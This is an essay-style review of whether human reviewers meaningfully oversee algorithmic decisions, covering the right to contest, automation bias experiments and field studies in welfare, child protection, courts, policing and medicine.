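Article 22 of the GDPR lists a right to contest a decision alongside the right to human intervention. The legal scholar Marco Almada, in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), describes intervention as a way for people to protect their rights. According to *Designing for Contestation* (2021), he wants systems to be "contestable by design", so that, at a minimum, users and third parties can get a person to intervene in a particular decision. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues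 that contesting a decision means more than having a person look again or registering disagreement. If a second officer reopens a man's file and reads the same tax records, the man has had human intervention, but he has not contested the decision until someone considers his proof and answers it.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, note that recent American proposals concentrate on controls that apply before launch or to whole systems. They argue for an individual right to contest as well, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Their argument is a reply to the view that institutional oversight is enough. A council can decide that fraud software is accurate enough to use, but that decision does not help a claimant whom the software has confused with somebody else. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) add that challenges can reveal systemic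 errors, so the institution needs them too.

The best objection to relying on appeals is that many people never make one. Green points out that a right to review after a decision puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, who may lack the means or knowledge to use that right. Remedies can also be slow. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey of social media users by Myers West in which 245 had chosen not to appeal. Some didn't know how, and others didn't expect a response. If 100 claimants have their payments wrongly stopped and 30 appeal, the other 70 go without their money even if the office decides every appeal correctly. If everybody appealed, the office might not cope. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, warns that human review could be too much work for a team of people.

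Green also argues that those who do get a review are unlikely to get a better decision, because people override algorithms badly. This is less convincing, because his evidence concerns people judging whether an algorithm's output is right, whereas an appeal can bring in evidence that neither the software nor an earlier reviewer had. His evidence therefore doesn't show whether officers would decide appeals well. To find out, an office would have to record how many appeals it upheld and check a sample of both the upheld and the rejected ones.

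The office can make it easier for claimants to challenge a decision. The EDPS says that explanations should be good enough for people to understand, review and challenge a decision. The man has nothing to dispute if the only reason in his letter is "irregular income pattern", but if the letter includes the second employer and the month, he knows what evidence to send. The office could also keep paying until he has had time to reply, though it would then lose money to fraudulent claimants.

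### The power to refuse

If an officer must sign every decision, managers need her cooperation. She can refuse to sign, ask for the instruction in writing or work slowly enough that someone asks why. She can do this even if she isn't good at spotting errors in single files. After the tenth call about the same kind of mistake, she may realise that the policy itself is wrong. When software stops payments by itself, nobody has this chance to notice the problem and resist.

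Two examples from the EDPS paper count against this hope. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and often sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. From 2014 to 2019, Poland used software to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

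The EDPS also describes a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system that was not, and some received none. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. This casts more doubt on reviewers' willingness to refuse than on their ability to catch errors, because an officer who refuses has to act against her employer's wishes.

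Refusal could still matter if it is rare. Ninety-nine officers may comply with an unlawful scheme, and the hundredth may take it to an ombudsman or a newspaper. Whether the safeguard works therefore depends less on how many staff comply than on whether they can object safely and whether anyone with power has to respond. Without that protection, an officer who must sign has to choose between losing her job and signing decisions she thinks are wrong. An office could instead give a few people a protected power to halt the system, without requiring anyone to sign 200 files a day.

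### Failures that an office could fix

Another defence is that reviewers may fail because of their working conditions. They may have too many files, poor training or no real authority, all of which their employer can change. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) recommends examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence, and an employer has some influence over each.

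The EDPS proposes several ways to improve human review. Reviewers should have enough time and should not have to fear consequences for overriding the system. Their training should include cases in which the system was wrong, because seeing failures can reduce automation bias. An office may also ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the system's output. Outside auditors should regularly check how much reviewers rely on the system.

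In one of the paper's examples, security screening software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted them. This keeps her alert when real threats are rare. A benefits office could similarly slip files with known mistakes into an officer's queue.

The EDPS also recommends having two people judge critical decisions, though this may help less than it seems to. If two officers each miss 80 errors in 100 and their misses are unrelated, 64 will get past both, so together they catch 36. But because they read the same score and tax records, they will probably miss many of the same errors and catch fewer than 36.

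The larger problem is cost. An officer who clears 200 files in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, she can do 24 a day, and the office needs more than eight times as many officers. It might as well have them decide the claims themselves. This defence may also be impossible to disprove, because someone can always say that the reviewers who failed needed more time. Its supporters should say how much time and training they think is enough, so that an office can test it.

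Green calls the possible gains from better design an open empirical question and thinks some improvement is likely. Like the EDPS, he suggests having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's recommendation. But he gives three reasons to doubt that training and design could fix everything.

**Checking a decision can be harder than making it.** Staff must judge software that was chosen because it predicts better than they do, a problem known as the irony of automation. Green adds that training can reduce automation bias but cannot eliminate it. Having the officer decide first partly avoids this, because she does her original job and looks again only at files where she and the software disagree. She still has to work out whether she or the software is right, though, and the office loses the time savings that may have been its reason for buying the software.

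**The policies require both rules and discretion.** Algorithms are valued for their consistency and reviewers for their flexibility. Green argues that a policy requiring both has no clear goal or measure of success. If the officer departs from the score in 15 files out of 100, nobody can say whether this is welcome flexibility or lost consistency. Lawmakers could list the facts that justify a departure, but that would turn part of her discretion into another rule, which still wouldn't cover Binns's unforeseen cases. Better training or screens cannot settle this, because someone has to decide how much inconsistency is acceptable.

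**Perfect review would still legitimise unjust systems.** Green's objection to police facial recognition would stand even if the repairs to human review worked. The objection does not apply to software that nobody thinks unjust, such as a well-tested tool for matching tax records.

The EDPS largely accepts this last point. It wants governments to prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights, and says that tools such as emotion recognition in recruitment should be rejected outright. It also wants institutional review to accompany human oversight, and suggests public evaluation and approval before deployment. Its proposed repairs would therefore add to a scheme like Green's, and he could accept most of them if an agency tested whether they worked.

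### If reviewers rarely catch errors

If officers who review scored files turn out to catch very few mistakes, the comparison defence covers only the few claimants whose decisions they correct. If they overturn as many correct decisions as wrong ones, it fails completely. The hope of fixing the failures would then depend on some office showing that better conditions change the result at a price it can afford. Individual justice would still be a reason for people to decide some cases themselves.

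The case for contestation would be almost unaffected, because it never relied on officers noticing problems unprompted. It would fail only if officers also rejected good evidence from claimants. The case for refusal would also survive, though Robodebt shows that requiring a signature is not enough to ensure officers refuse when they should.

Individual review can also be defended as a right, whether or not it improves results. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) holds that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if someone calculates that they would be better off without them. On this view, a claimant is owed a hearing even if hearings correct few errors. The officer would still need the power to change the result, because otherwise the decision would already be final before the hearing began.

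These surviving arguments favour an officer the claimant can reach over one who confirms recommendations the claimant never hears about. The GDPR can have the opposite effect, because Article 22 does not apply when a reviewer has real authority over the decision. The claimant then loses the article's right to contest the decision, although national law may still allow an ordinary appeal.

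## Do reviewers catch errors in experiments?

An officer who confirms recommendations protects claimants only if she notices the wrong ones. Green thinks people cannot do this reliably, while defenders of review think catching some errors is worthwhile. Observing a working office rarely settles the matter, because nobody there knows which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, the researchers know the right answers, decide how often the software errs, and can compare people working with and without it.

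### Why checking a good system is hard

Someone who checks a system that is usually right will rarely find an error. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) cites vigilance studies, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. More accurate software makes it harder to stay alert, because the reviewer sees fewer mistakes. She also has other work, and will reasonably attend to that instead of to software that has been right for weeks.

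The order in which a reviewer sees information also affects her judgment. People tend to judge from the first answer they receive, an effect called anchoring, and then look for evidence that agrees with it. An officer who has just seen a high fraud score may take a second job in the tax records as confirmation, when she would otherwise have wondered whether the records had mixed up two people with the same name.

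Workload adds to both problems. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure seemed to increase over-reliance on software. *Computer Says No* (2021) adds that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly. This complicates Elish's argument, because the threat of blame that makes an officer a moral crumple zone may also make her more careful, but only if she has enough time.

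Lastly, people lose skills they don't use, a danger Bainbridge saw in operators who seldom had to take over. An officer who has confirmed scores for five years may be worse at judging a claim than when she started, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect this.

### Following wrong advice

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had it showed two kinds of automation bias. They made omission errors, missing events that the computer didn't report, and commission errors, following its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which they had learned were reliable, contradicted it.

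Specialists make commission errors as well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

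| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not include the radiologists' ratings of the same images without suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Still, a reviewer who adopts most of the wrong suggestions is not providing the oversight that lawmakers intend.

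Wrong advice from a language model did less damage in a study of physicians in *NEJM AI*. According to LaPresse's *AI in medicina* (2026), their diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% without deliberately wrong suggestions and 73.3% with them. Doctors with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable, the opposite of what Dratsch and colleagues found, so experience is not a dependable protection.

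Deference also varies widely between settings. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 study mainly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall, and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies. Other studies in the review found clinicians dismissing alerts or trusting the AI too little.

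### Physicians and a failing AI

A reviewer may have to notice that a whole system has gone wrong, as well as catch single mistakes. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants whom they describe as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but scripted its advice to be right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and never in the last ten. In those last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign of trouble.

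Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half had to classify each sound first and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing. The European Data Protection Supervisor and Green both suggest something similar for human review.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants followed its wrong advice about 42% of the time. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, the number rose to 18.

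In the last block, people who had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw it straight away. The two groups' scores changed differently across the blocks by more than chance would easily explain. But each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and it is safer to conclude only that forming a view first did not help.

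The forced group's first answers make this more worrying, because they did not get significantly worse as the AI failed, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the answers people gave after seeing its advice. In those blocks, people changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Their confidence in their own first answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI, though they call this explanation tentative.

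The first block shows a different problem with review. The people using the AI scored 81%, while the AI alone would have scored 90%. They made a good system's results worse, and later corrected only some of a bad system's errors.

### Deference that depends on the case

In several experiments, people accepted some of the software's advice and rejected the rest, sometimes for bad reasons. The term "automation bias" suggests that they would accept all of it.

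Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some heard that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. In a second study, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, so the result may not apply to officials at other times.

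Professionals in the European Commission research centre's experiment followed unfair advice as readily as fair advice, but their behaviour was not just blind obedience. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2023) describes how 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between 12 pairs of applicants. One AI ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" one favoured men and Germans. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

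Few participants followed either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more from the experiment by always following it. But the advice affected whom they picked. Working alone, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men over women and Germans over Italians.

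Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine's advice even when it is good, and report that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Overrides are therefore not necessarily evidence of careful review. The participants also knew what was wrong with the tool and rejected much of its advice, yet its bias still affected their decisions. This casts doubt on Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on reviewers being aware of their tendency to defer.

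Americans who screened job applicants did much the same. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people assess candidates with simulated AI systems that preferred some races to others. The participants' choices mirrored those preferences, according to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the trade magazine HCAMag.

Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran experiments on how people use risk scores. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they built one tool from the records of 47,141 American defendants released before trial, about 30% of whom were rearrested or missed court, and another for loans. They then recruited members of the public online to predict outcomes with the tools' help, and presented the scores in several ways.

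In almost every version of Green and Chen's experiments, people predicted more accurately with a score than without one. But in every version, they could not tell how accurate they or the tool had been, and they did not rely on the tool more when it was right. They also responded to the scores in racially biased ways. So the gain came from having a useful score, and there was no sign that people knew when to depart from it. Green and Chen warned that judges and loan officers might behave differently.

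Green and Chen went on to study decisions as well as predictions. NeurIPS's summary of Chen's lecture on this work, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, reports that participants shown risk scores became more averse to risk. Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020) concludes that if officials reacted similarly, scores could shift public policy without any public debate. An agency might therefore see its staff's predictions improve without noticing that their decisions had also become stricter.

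### People and AI compared with either alone

Single experiments can mislead. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. To compare results across tasks, it uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

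| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, all experiments | −0.23 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |

In the first row, people usually did better with AI, which is good news for anyone introducing it. Review requirements raise a different question, whether the software does better with a person than without one. The third row suggests that adding a person made results worse where the software was better than the person. In over 95% of the setups, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how mandated review normally works.

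In one set of experiments, people used an AI that was 73% accurate to spot fake hotel reviews, and another of the same accuracy to identify birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, a little worse than the AI by itself. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

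If that is right, the irony of automation has serious consequences. Agencies that buy software for its better predictions are in the third row, where a reviewer does harm on average. Lobel's condition for removing the reviewer, that the reviewer's involvement makes decisions worse, would often be met.

The results vary widely around the average, though, and the third row measures accuracy on the whole task. If a study measured the share of right answers, a reviewer who wrongly overruled ten small decisions and corrected one catastrophic one would count as a loss in *g*. The results also cover only studies published up to June 2023, when AI systems were much weaker. If the pattern persists, better AI would move more tasks into the group where people lower the accuracy, but only newer experiments can show whether it does.

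### Prompts, explanations and training

Schlicker and colleagues' result conflicts with earlier findings on cognitive forcing. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported that making people think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by having them decide first, reduced over-reliance compared with showing them an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least. In 2025 de Jong and colleagues also reported less over-reliance when the AI gave only part of its explanation.

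The studies may not contradict each other. Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with ordinary explanations, and Schlicker and colleagues compared it with seeing the advice first, so forcing could work better than the first but not the second. The heart-sound study also used an AI whose performance collapsed within 40 cases after a strong recommendation, and a task at which participants rated their own skill as middling. A person who is unsure what she heard has little reason to defend her first answer. Forcing might work better for an officer who has read a letter and knows what it says. At present, lawmakers have no good reason to assume that a box for the officer's preliminary view will make her catch errors.

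Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference in the pooled experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers to see whether participants ever found out the right answers. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, humans and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty around that figure includes zero. An explanation may be useful only to someone who can check whether it tends to go with correct advice.

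Only 10 of the 74 papers gave feedback to any of their participants, and none assigned it at random, so studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly.

Reviewers' decisions also depend on what they are told about the system's record. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a study of 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Decisions improved when people were told how the AI had done on past cases similar to the one in front of them, especially when it was confident and wrong. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions. If a benefits office had checked enough files to know that its software is often mistaken about people with common names, it could note this beside their scores.

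Evidence on training is mixed. Two researchers who commented on the *NEJM AI* study told LaPresse that AI training did not protect doctors and might make them less vigilant by giving them a sense of competence. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the United States Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the public, which the paper links to decision-making training. But the academy also selects its students, so they may have differed before any training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that a warning reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted. HCAMag reports that bias in the hiring experiment fell by only 13% when participants first took a test meant to reveal their unconscious preferences.

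### How far the laboratory resembles the office

Some differences between experiments and offices make laboratory reviewers look worse than real ones. Most participants are new to the task and have nothing at stake. According to Berger and colleagues, a typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Researchers also often give participants only the information the software has. Gaudeul and colleagues did this on purpose, and the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study could not talk to the patient. This removes the best reason to expect a reviewer to help, which is that she may know something the software doesn't.

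Other features of experiments make reviewers look better. People in a study know that someone is watching, and they don't have a queue of 200 files. Errors are also unusually common. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, whereas an officer checking a good system might see one mistake in a day. But errors can be common in real systems too, as they were in Michigan's fraud software.

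Lack of feedback is normal in much of the work that laws require people to review, though Berger and colleagues treat it as a flaw in the research. An officer who wrongly stops a payment never hears that she was wrong if the claimant gives up. For such work, the experiments without feedback are more realistic, and their results are worse. To get the better results, an office would have to create the feedback itself, for example by having a second team investigate a random sample of the officer's files and tell her what it found.

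The most informative experiment would use real caseworkers over several months. All of them would get files containing some evidence the software lacked, and the researchers would randomly vary how much time they had and whether they got feedback. The researchers would also score the software alone on the same files. Green's third step would be in doubt if the caseworkers corrected clearly more errors than they introduced, at a workload an agency could afford. If they failed to do so even with enough time, good evidence and regular feedback, it would be hard to keep blaming working conditions.

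## Do reviewers catch errors in courts, agencies and clinics?

Researchers who study real decisions, unlike those who run experiments, usually don't know which decisions were right. In August 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can say whether that was a mistake, because nobody knows whether he would have come to court if released. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistakes become visible only if she is lenient and something goes wrong.

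### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a risk tool recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge jails 20 of them anyway. Of the 80 she releases, eight (one in ten) miss court. If ten of the 20 she jailed would also have missed court, she chose her overrides well. If only two would have, she did no better than choosing at random. No one can tell which is true from the court's records, because they don't include what the 20 would have done if released.

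Researchers can partly get around this where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so researchers can use the behavior of people lenient judges release to estimate how the people strict judges jail would have behaved if released. The estimate is for a group, so it can't establish whether jailing White was right.

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection workers had access to a risk score in some randomly chosen cases. Hospitals record children's injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family, so the cases with and without the score can be compared directly. Children had fewer hospital stays for injuries when workers had access to the score. Access also reduced racial disproportion in investigations of low-risk children, although few families in the area were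 Black. The experiment compares decisions made with and without the score, so it doesn't show whether workers corrected the score's mistakes.

### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from county records. For the highest-risk cases, the system recommends an investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

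For a time, a fault made the tool read some records as zero and display wrong scores. Most were close to the correct scores, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff did in 11,802 referrals. They found that staff investigated 66% of the cases the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, compared with 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

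Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were usually sound, since the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of review, because staff doing their actual jobs noticed real errors that nobody had told them about. But they mostly noticed scores that were too low. Except among the highest scores, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families whose scores were right, and even among the highest they investigated more than half of the families flagged by mistake. A benefits office with the same pattern would catch fraud that its software missed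 but still stop payments to many honest people.

The study also treats the correctly calculated score as the right answer. Such a score can still be wrong about a family, and studying the fault cannot show how often staff notice that kind of error.

### Who corrected whose bias?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the same tool, deciding alone, would have treated Black and white children more unequally than the county's staff did. After the county sent the researchers corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations.

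| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff gave reasons for departing from the score. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one said that a prison sentence from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The tool counted criminal records, so ignoring old ones could make a difference.

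The table is weaker evidence for the staff than it first appears. The staff made the outcome much more equal than the tool alone would have, but hardly more equal than they had without any tool. The bottom row is also based on the assumption that the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, and another cut-off would have produced a different gap. The accuracy result reversed after the correction. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the staff using it in the first analysis, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected one. Stapleton and colleagues now say they cannot tell which is more accurate.

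Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never meant to remove its staff. They compared 79,725 referrals from before and after the county introduced the tool. Referrals involving Black children had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals of children from their homes by about 1.7 points, though that estimate is less certain.

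Most of the improvement was in the highest-scoring cases, where the system recommends an investigation by default and staff have the least freedom. This suggests that the tool limited the staff's bias, the opposite of what the first study suggested. Both can be true, since one study compares the staff with the tool and the other compares them with their own past decisions. Two of the three researchers in the later study helped to develop the tool, but others can check their method. The researchers also report that the overall gap narrowed sharply in the first year and then widened again, although the improvement lasted among the highest-scoring cases.

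### Staff who ignored the score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of child protection team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The transcripts cover 207 referrals, and teams spent about 12 minutes on each. Teams read each report, discussed it and reached a view. Some teams, chosen at random, could then see a risk score.

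A high score changed the final decision in only two cases. Workers took a score that matched the team's view as confirmation and dismissed mid-range scores as useless. When a score contradicted that view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that it gave too much weight to a family's history or missed something in the new report.

Some of these explanations were reasonable, because the tool did not use the new report. Others were guesses. Workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool had no data on criminal records. Few workers understood how the tool worked, and one admitted not reading the training material.

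These workers had time, colleagues and information that the tool lacked. They decided each case themselves and then looked for reasons to keep their decision, so they neither rubber-stamped the tool's output nor really reviewed it. Deciding first kept them from following bad scores, but it probably also kept them from learning from good ones. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so nobody knows how many of the dismissed scores were right.

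### Judges who overrule the tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in an American city. They estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which can't be observed. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose their overrides no better than chance.

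About one judge in ten did improve on the algorithm by overriding it. An earlier draft by Angelova and colleagues reports that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. A court would need the same kind of estimate the researchers made to identify them, because it could not do so by asking judges or counting their overrides.

It is easier to call an override a mistake in bail than in sentencing, because a bail decision is largely a prediction about what the defendant will do before trial. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia judges who saw risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores changed some sentences, but the judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the researchers found no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

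In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if the judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. The biggest change would have been that defendants under 23 were imprisoned more, relative to older ones, so the judges were more lenient with young people than the tool recommended. Youth is a good predictor of reoffending, but many people think it is a reason for mercy. If the judges thought so too, they were pursuing an aim that was not built into the tool, and an accuracy test would wrongly count this against them.

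What happened in Kentucky is harder to defend. In 2011 the legislature recommended that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without asking for money. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the share of these defendants released by 37 points, but it rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%.

The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which widened the gap. Facts the tool lacked are unlikely to explain all of this, because they would have to count against Black defendants so regularly.

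Kentucky judges had seen risk levels before 2011, so the new law gave them a recommendation but no new information. McKay reports that lenient decisions nevertheless became 50% more common for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off (another version of the paper, by Albright, puts the increase at 30–40%). Albright thinks judges became more lenient because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. A judge who expects to take all the blame for leniency and none for needless detention has a reason to override recommendations for leniency, however well she can predict.

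Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). A judge making the first decision about release received risk scores and a recommendation only in randomly selected cases. The tool made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), a further analysis by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others, found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy and that the tool deciding alone would have been less accurate than the judge.

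This conflicts with the result for the 90%. The Wisconsin tool may have been cruder, or the judge may have been one of the better judges. A trial with one judge cannot show what most judges would do, and random assignment doesn't reveal how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, so researchers must still infer that.

### Matches on a London street

Police officers who check facial recognition alerts have far less evidence to work from. For a 2019 report, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition. Cameras scanned passers-by and alerted officers when a face resembled one on a watchlist. Of the 42 alerts the researchers could assess, officers judged 26 credible enough to act on. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The system had matched eight of the people stopped correctly and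 14 incorrectly.

The officers believed well over half the alerts, although only eight of the 42 proved correct. They rejected 16, which probably spared some innocent people a stop, but since nobody stopped those 16 people, we don't know whether the officers were right about them. Facial recognition has improved since 2019, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. But an officer comparing two faces in a hurry still has much the same task, as the Detroit arrest showed in a slower setting.

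### Doctors without their AI

Reviewers can also get worse at the job while doing it. In 2025 a team led by Krzysztof Budzyń published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The team compared colonoscopies done without AI before the centres adopted it with those done without AI afterwards, when doctors were using it for some patients.

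Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the two periods were only a few months apart.

The study included only 19 doctors and was not randomised, so the patients may have differed or the doctors may have been busier. It also can't show whether the doctors would have regained their skill with practice. Still, a six-point fall in specialists' performance should worry anyone who expects a person to take over when the software fails. The fall also makes the Allegheny County result look less secure, because staff there had learned to judge cases before they had a score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises the question of whether people hired later would do as well.

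### What separates the settings where review helped

**Authority** explains little of the difference. Judges have more power to overrule a tool than anyone else in these studies, and most of those who overruled one did worse than the algorithm. Allegheny County's staff needed a supervisor's approval to ignore the strongest recommendations, and they still ignored them a third of the time.

Feedback alone doesn't explain it either. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the Allegheny County staff never learned what happened to the families they had decided about. London officers could find out soon after a stop whether they had the right person, but a handful of trials gave them little chance to learn from it. Judges hear about defendants who commit crimes after release but almost never about people they jailed unnecessarily. Such one-sided feedback may be worse than none, because it teaches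 them only to be stricter.

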